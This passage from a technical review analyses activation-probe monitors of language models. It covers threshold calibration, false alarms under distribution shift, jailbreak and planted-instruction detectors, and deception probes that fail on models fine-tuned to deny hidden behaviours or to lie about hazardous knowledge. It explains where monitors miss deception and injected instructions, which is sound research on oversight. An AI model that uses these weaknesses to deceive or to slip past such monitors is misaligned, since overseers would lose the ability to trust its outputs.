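- an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the text, to test what an outside observer could infer.

No model distinguished the targeted alterations from sham runs. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, the AUC was 0.5007, and a statistical test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. The two models had d′ values of 0.017 and 0.022. The pooled d′ was only 0.004, probably because one model nearly always answered "no" and the other "yes", and pooling opposite biases lowers d′.

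The activations contained information about the change. Probes at the altered layer detected it with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other. A copy of the first model, fine-tuned to report one type of change, answered all 200 test trials correctly.

These results do not contradict Lindsey's, because the models were smaller and the alterations different. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence still carried some information about whether it had been altered. It averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham run, which gives an AUC of 0.647, or a d′ of about 0.5. This was the best result among eight models, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Logit margins might be more informative, as they were for the model that answered YES to every logic problem.

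GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38.0% of trials with a random direction, 6.7% with the targeted alteration and 4.5% of sham runs. Ferrara sees such results as a response to disturbance, not as access to the altered object. But a random direction is also a change, so "yes" is the right answer to the question the model received. The model's answers distinguished random directions from sham runs, with a d′ of about 1.4, but did not distinguish targeted alterations from sham runs. For this model, Ferrara matched the random direction to the targeted alteration in size but not in effect on the output, so the random direction may have been more disruptive. The experiment also had no control questions, so it cannot show whether the model detected a change or was pushed towards "yes".

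## Applying a fixed threshold to new data

An experimenter can choose a threshold after seeing all the scores, but a detector used on new cases needs one beforehand. The usual method is to run the detector on calibration data, which are ordinary cases without the property, and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, often 1% or 5%, score above it. The false-alarm rate stays at that level only if later cases without the property score like the calibration data.

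### Two ways for a threshold to fail

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for absent cases and 3 for present ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. A threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms and 91% hits. On new data, every score might rise by 1, perhaps because the texts are more technical. The ranking stays the same, but 26% of absent cases now exceed the threshold. If instead only the absent cases' scores rise, by 2, perhaps because the new harmless texts resemble the texts the probe was trained to find, the two distributions overlap much more, so the AUC falls as well.

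| | Calibration data | All scores rise by 1 | Only absent cases rise, by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| False alarms, old threshold | 5% | 26% | 64% |
| Hits, old threshold | 91% | 99% | 91% |
| Balanced error, old threshold | 7% | 13% | 36% |
| Balanced error, best new threshold | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| Hits, new threshold with 5% false alarms | 91% | 91% | 26% |

To find out why a probe's error has risen on new data, an experimenter keeps the probe's weights, refits only the threshold on labelled new data, and measures the balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate) on further new cases. If all the scores have shifted by the same amount, the error returns to its old level. If the score distributions of the two classes have moved closer together, most of the error remains, and only a new probe or other evidence can reduce it.

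This test needs labelled cases of both present and absent features. Absent cases alone are enough to restore the false-alarm rate, but they would not show that the hit rate had fallen from 91% to 26%.

### A limit set on curated prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors for jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. One was a linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts for each of four chat models. They set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same threshold to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages, before refitting it on ToxicChat. The hit rates and AUCs in the table are averages over twelve groups of jailbreaks.

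| Target model | AUC | False alarms on ToxicChat / WildChat, Dolly threshold | Hits, Dolly threshold | False alarms on ToxicChat, refitted | Hits, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 20% / 23% | 95% | 4% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12% / 17% | 88% | 3% | 68% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 17% / 26% | 77% | 3% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16% / 15% | 77% | 5% | 40% |

Chance does not explain the excess. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, with 200 calibration prompts, a rate of up to about 9% would be compatible with a true limit of 5%.

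Refitting the threshold restored the false-alarm rate but lowered the hit rate by 20 to 36 percentage points, so the scores had not all shifted equally. The jailbreaks were the same throughout, and only the harmless prompts' scores had moved towards theirs, by about 0.8 standard deviations for Llama-2. Assuming a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, the Llama-2 probe's d′ was about 3.3 there and 2.5 on ToxicChat, which correspond to AUCs of 0.99 and 0.96. The false-alarm rate at the original threshold quadrupled, but a reader comparing only the AUCs would hardly notice the change.

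*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested activation monitors on several tasks. One monitor predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before the model had written anything. A threshold set to allow 10% false alarms gave 11.4% false alarms and 81% hits. The threshold was set on 372 absent cases, and with a sample that size the false-alarm rate will often differ from 10% by 1.5 points or more, so the difference here is not evidence of a shift.

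In another task, monitors predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. Thresholds intended to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on 75 test cases. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of at least 14 false alarms in 75 (18.7%) would be 0.17%, so the scores had almost certainly changed between calibration and test.

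The limit on false alarms must also apply to the right unit, which in this task is the case. Each case consisted of ten attempts by the agent, and a monitor raised a false alarm if any harmless attempt exceeded the threshold. If attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would trigger one. Gao avoided this error by using the highest score in each case to set the threshold.

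### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

*The Entanglement Wall* gives a much clearer example of distributions that move together. For each of five language models, the probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The threshold was set to detect about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. On a broad test with 320 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the probes had AUCs above 0.99 and falsely flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless ones.

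The same probes and thresholds were then applied to 70 matched pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but only one asked for something harmful. The paper refit the threshold using cross-validation that kept both requests in a pair in the same fold.

| Target model | AUC, broad test | AUC, matched pairs | Hits | False alarms | Balanced error, old threshold | Balanced error, refitted |
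|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 37% | 23% |

Refitting the thresholds cut error by 14 to 21 percentage points, so the old thresholds were badly placed. But errors of 23% to 33% remained, whereas the AUCs on the broad test imply errors of 1% to 3% at the best threshold. The remaining errors were predictable from the AUCs on the new data, which under the standard assumptions imply errors of 22% to 36% at the best threshold.

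Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time, more often than expected from the AUCs. A shared topic raises or lowers both scores in a pair, so comparing them cancels its effect. A detector scores one request at a time and cannot make that comparison.

The activations did contain the distinction. Training new classifiers on the matched pairs, for three of the models, raised AUCs to 0.980–0.995 and cut balanced errors to 4–11%. The old probes had therefore learned a direction that worked for the broad contrast but not for this one. However, a classifier that counted words reached an AUC of 0.955 when trained on the same pairs, so these results are weak evidence that the models represent harmfulness. Language models wrote the pairs and one person labelled them, which may have left clues to the labels in the wording.

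### What AUC leaves out at low false-alarm rates

A monitor that checks every message must have a very low false-alarm rate, so only the far left of the ROC curve matters. The region with false-alarm rates below 1% covers one hundredth of the plot's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector could have no hits until the false-alarm rate reached 5%, then detect everything, and still have an AUC of 0.95.

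Less extreme curves also differ a great deal in this region. The next table shows three detectors that each have normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.95 but differ in the slope of the z-ROC. The slope is below 1 when scores vary more among present cases than among absent ones.

| z-ROC slope | AUC | Hits at 5% false alarms | Hits at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 82% | 70% |
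| 1 | 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 69% | 30% |

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on mostly real ones. Their chosen probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model that read the text detected 55%. The probe's hit rate is close to the 50% in the middle row of the table, so the result is not unusual. An AUC of 0.95 is not very high for a detector limited to a 1% false-alarm rate.

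On the same high-stakes task, Gao tested a monitor that combined a probe with features of the wording. The monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of high-stakes inputs at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. The probe alone had an AUC of 0.945 and detected 50%. Under an equal-variance normal model, a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 should detect 78% at a 5% false-alarm rate. But this monitor's actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7%, so its threshold was stricter than the limit required.

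This strictness came from the small number of calibration cases. Gao wanted 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 5%. With 69 absent cases, only the highest of their scores met this standard as a threshold. A new absent case from the same distribution exceeds that score about once in 70 times. By the exact form of the rule of three, at least 59 absent cases are needed for any threshold to qualify, and at least 299 for a 1% limit.

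In Gao's most extreme result, from the task with the planted instructions, one monitor had an AUC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. It also raised no false alarms, so this threshold may again have been too strict. The contrast looks larger than it would if both measures used the same unit, because the AUC was calculated over single attempts and the hit rate over cases of ten attempts.

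### What later tests found about deception probes

Deception probes show how much a reported hit rate can depend on the threshold. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of texts with instructions to be honest or to deceive. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these probes separated deceptive from honest responses on Llama-3.3-70B with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but that they also respond to some texts that are merely about deception.

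Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a threshold intended to give 1% false alarms on a calibration set, and reported hit rates of at least 96%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce these hit rates only by following the released code where it differs from the paper's description. The paper describes averaging the probe's scores over the tokens of each response and using the 99th percentile of these averages as the threshold. The code instead pools the scores of all tokens from all responses and uses the 99th percentile of those.

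With the threshold set as described, the hit rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. This is surprising because single-token scores usually vary more than averages, which should have made the pooled threshold stricter. One possible reason is that long responses contribute more tokens to the pool, so a few short responses with high averages would have had little effect on the pooled threshold. Cooney and colleagues do not explain why the hit rate fell rather than rose, but they note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found the threshold unstable, with the hit rate changing greatly between layers.

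Cooney and colleagues then built their own version of the probe and set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They tested it on models prompted to lie and on 13 models fine-tuned to deny a hidden behaviour. The median balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus the balanced error, was 0.85 for the prompted models and 0.52 for the fine-tuned ones. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

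These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the loss comes from the threshold and how much from lower sensitivity. Under the standard assumptions, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 68% at the best threshold, and an AUC of 0.91 to 83%. Refitting the threshold might raise the accuracy on trained liars from 52% to about 68%, but the rest of the loss comes from lower sensitivity. The estimate is rough because the medians combine several models. For one of the hidden behaviours, the probe did no better when the behaviour was produced by a prompt instead of training (AUC 0.68, balanced accuracy 0.50), so the kind of lie may matter more than whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it.

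*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports a larger mismatch between ranking and detection with a similar probe. In one dataset, Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests showed that it knows them. The probe ranked these lies above honest answers with an AUC of 0.936. But nearly all the scores in this dataset fell below the threshold, which had been set on Alpaca, so the probe flagged none of the 139 lies and practically none of the 2,000 honest answers.

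A threshold suited to this dataset could in principle give a balanced accuracy of about 86%. But most of that accuracy might come from wording, because checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916. Among identically worded replies, the probe's AUC was 0.779.

Refitting the threshold helped less across all five of the model's datasets. At the Alpaca threshold, the probe caught 28% of lies on average and flagged 3% of honest answers. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold on each dataset's own honest answers, the probe caught 32% of lies with at most 1% of honest answers flagged, and 66% with at most 10% flagged. The average AUC was 0.778, and on one dataset it was 0.338, so most of the failure came from how the probe ranked lies against honest answers.

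Retraining can change the ranking. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), training a probe for a particular type of deception raised its AUC on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. An AUC of 0.697 still gives a balanced accuracy of only about 64%, even at the best threshold.

Every such test depends on the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels in another of the datasets that Al Zami and colleagues later used. The model disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If a third of the supposed lies were honest mistakes, even a perfect detector would appear to miss a third of the lies, and a threshold refitted on those labels could be misplaced.

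### How many alarms are correct

Tehabsim and colleagues point out that even modest false-alarm rates are costly when most inputs are harmless. The precision, or share of alarms that are correct, depends on the share p of cases that have the property:

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, most alarms from a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate are false. Among 100,000 responses, the detector flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. On a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses, about 99% of its alarms would be correct.

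| Share of cases with the property | Correct alarms at F = 5% | At F = 1% | At F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

For rare properties, a better hit rate hardly helps. In the example, raising it from 95% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would increase it to 16%. A threshold that produces more false alarms on new data can therefore do a lot of harm. If the false-alarm rate were 20% instead of the intended 5%, as with the Llama-2 jailbreak probe, that share would fall from 1.9% to 0.5%.

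Actual probes often have much lower hit rates at strict false-alarm limits. The four jailbreak probes had thresholds set to give 1% false alarms on real users' prompts. They detected 19% to 42% of jailbreaks, with false-alarm rates of 0.4% to 1.2%. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, between 1.5% and 9% of their alarms would be correct. The 9% figure is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in 500 harmless prompts.

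A stricter threshold can make alarms far more reliable without changing the probe. In the example with 95% hits and 1% false alarms, d′ is 3.97. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe using the criterion that maximises accuracy would detect 60% of the deceptive responses and flag 0.01% of the honest ones, so 86% of alarms would be correct. As with a very cautious oracle, the 86% figure depends on the far tail of a normal distribution. Confirming the false-alarm rate would take about 30,000 honest responses.

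The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what follows an alarm. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using a probe as a first filter, since it takes little compute, and sending the uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, this combination did better than either method alone with the same amount of compute. If a second detector with the same error rates examined every alarm in the example and its errors were independent of the first's, 90% of the alarms it confirmed would be correct. Two detectors that respond to the same misleading wording would make many of the same errors, so the actual share would probably be lower.
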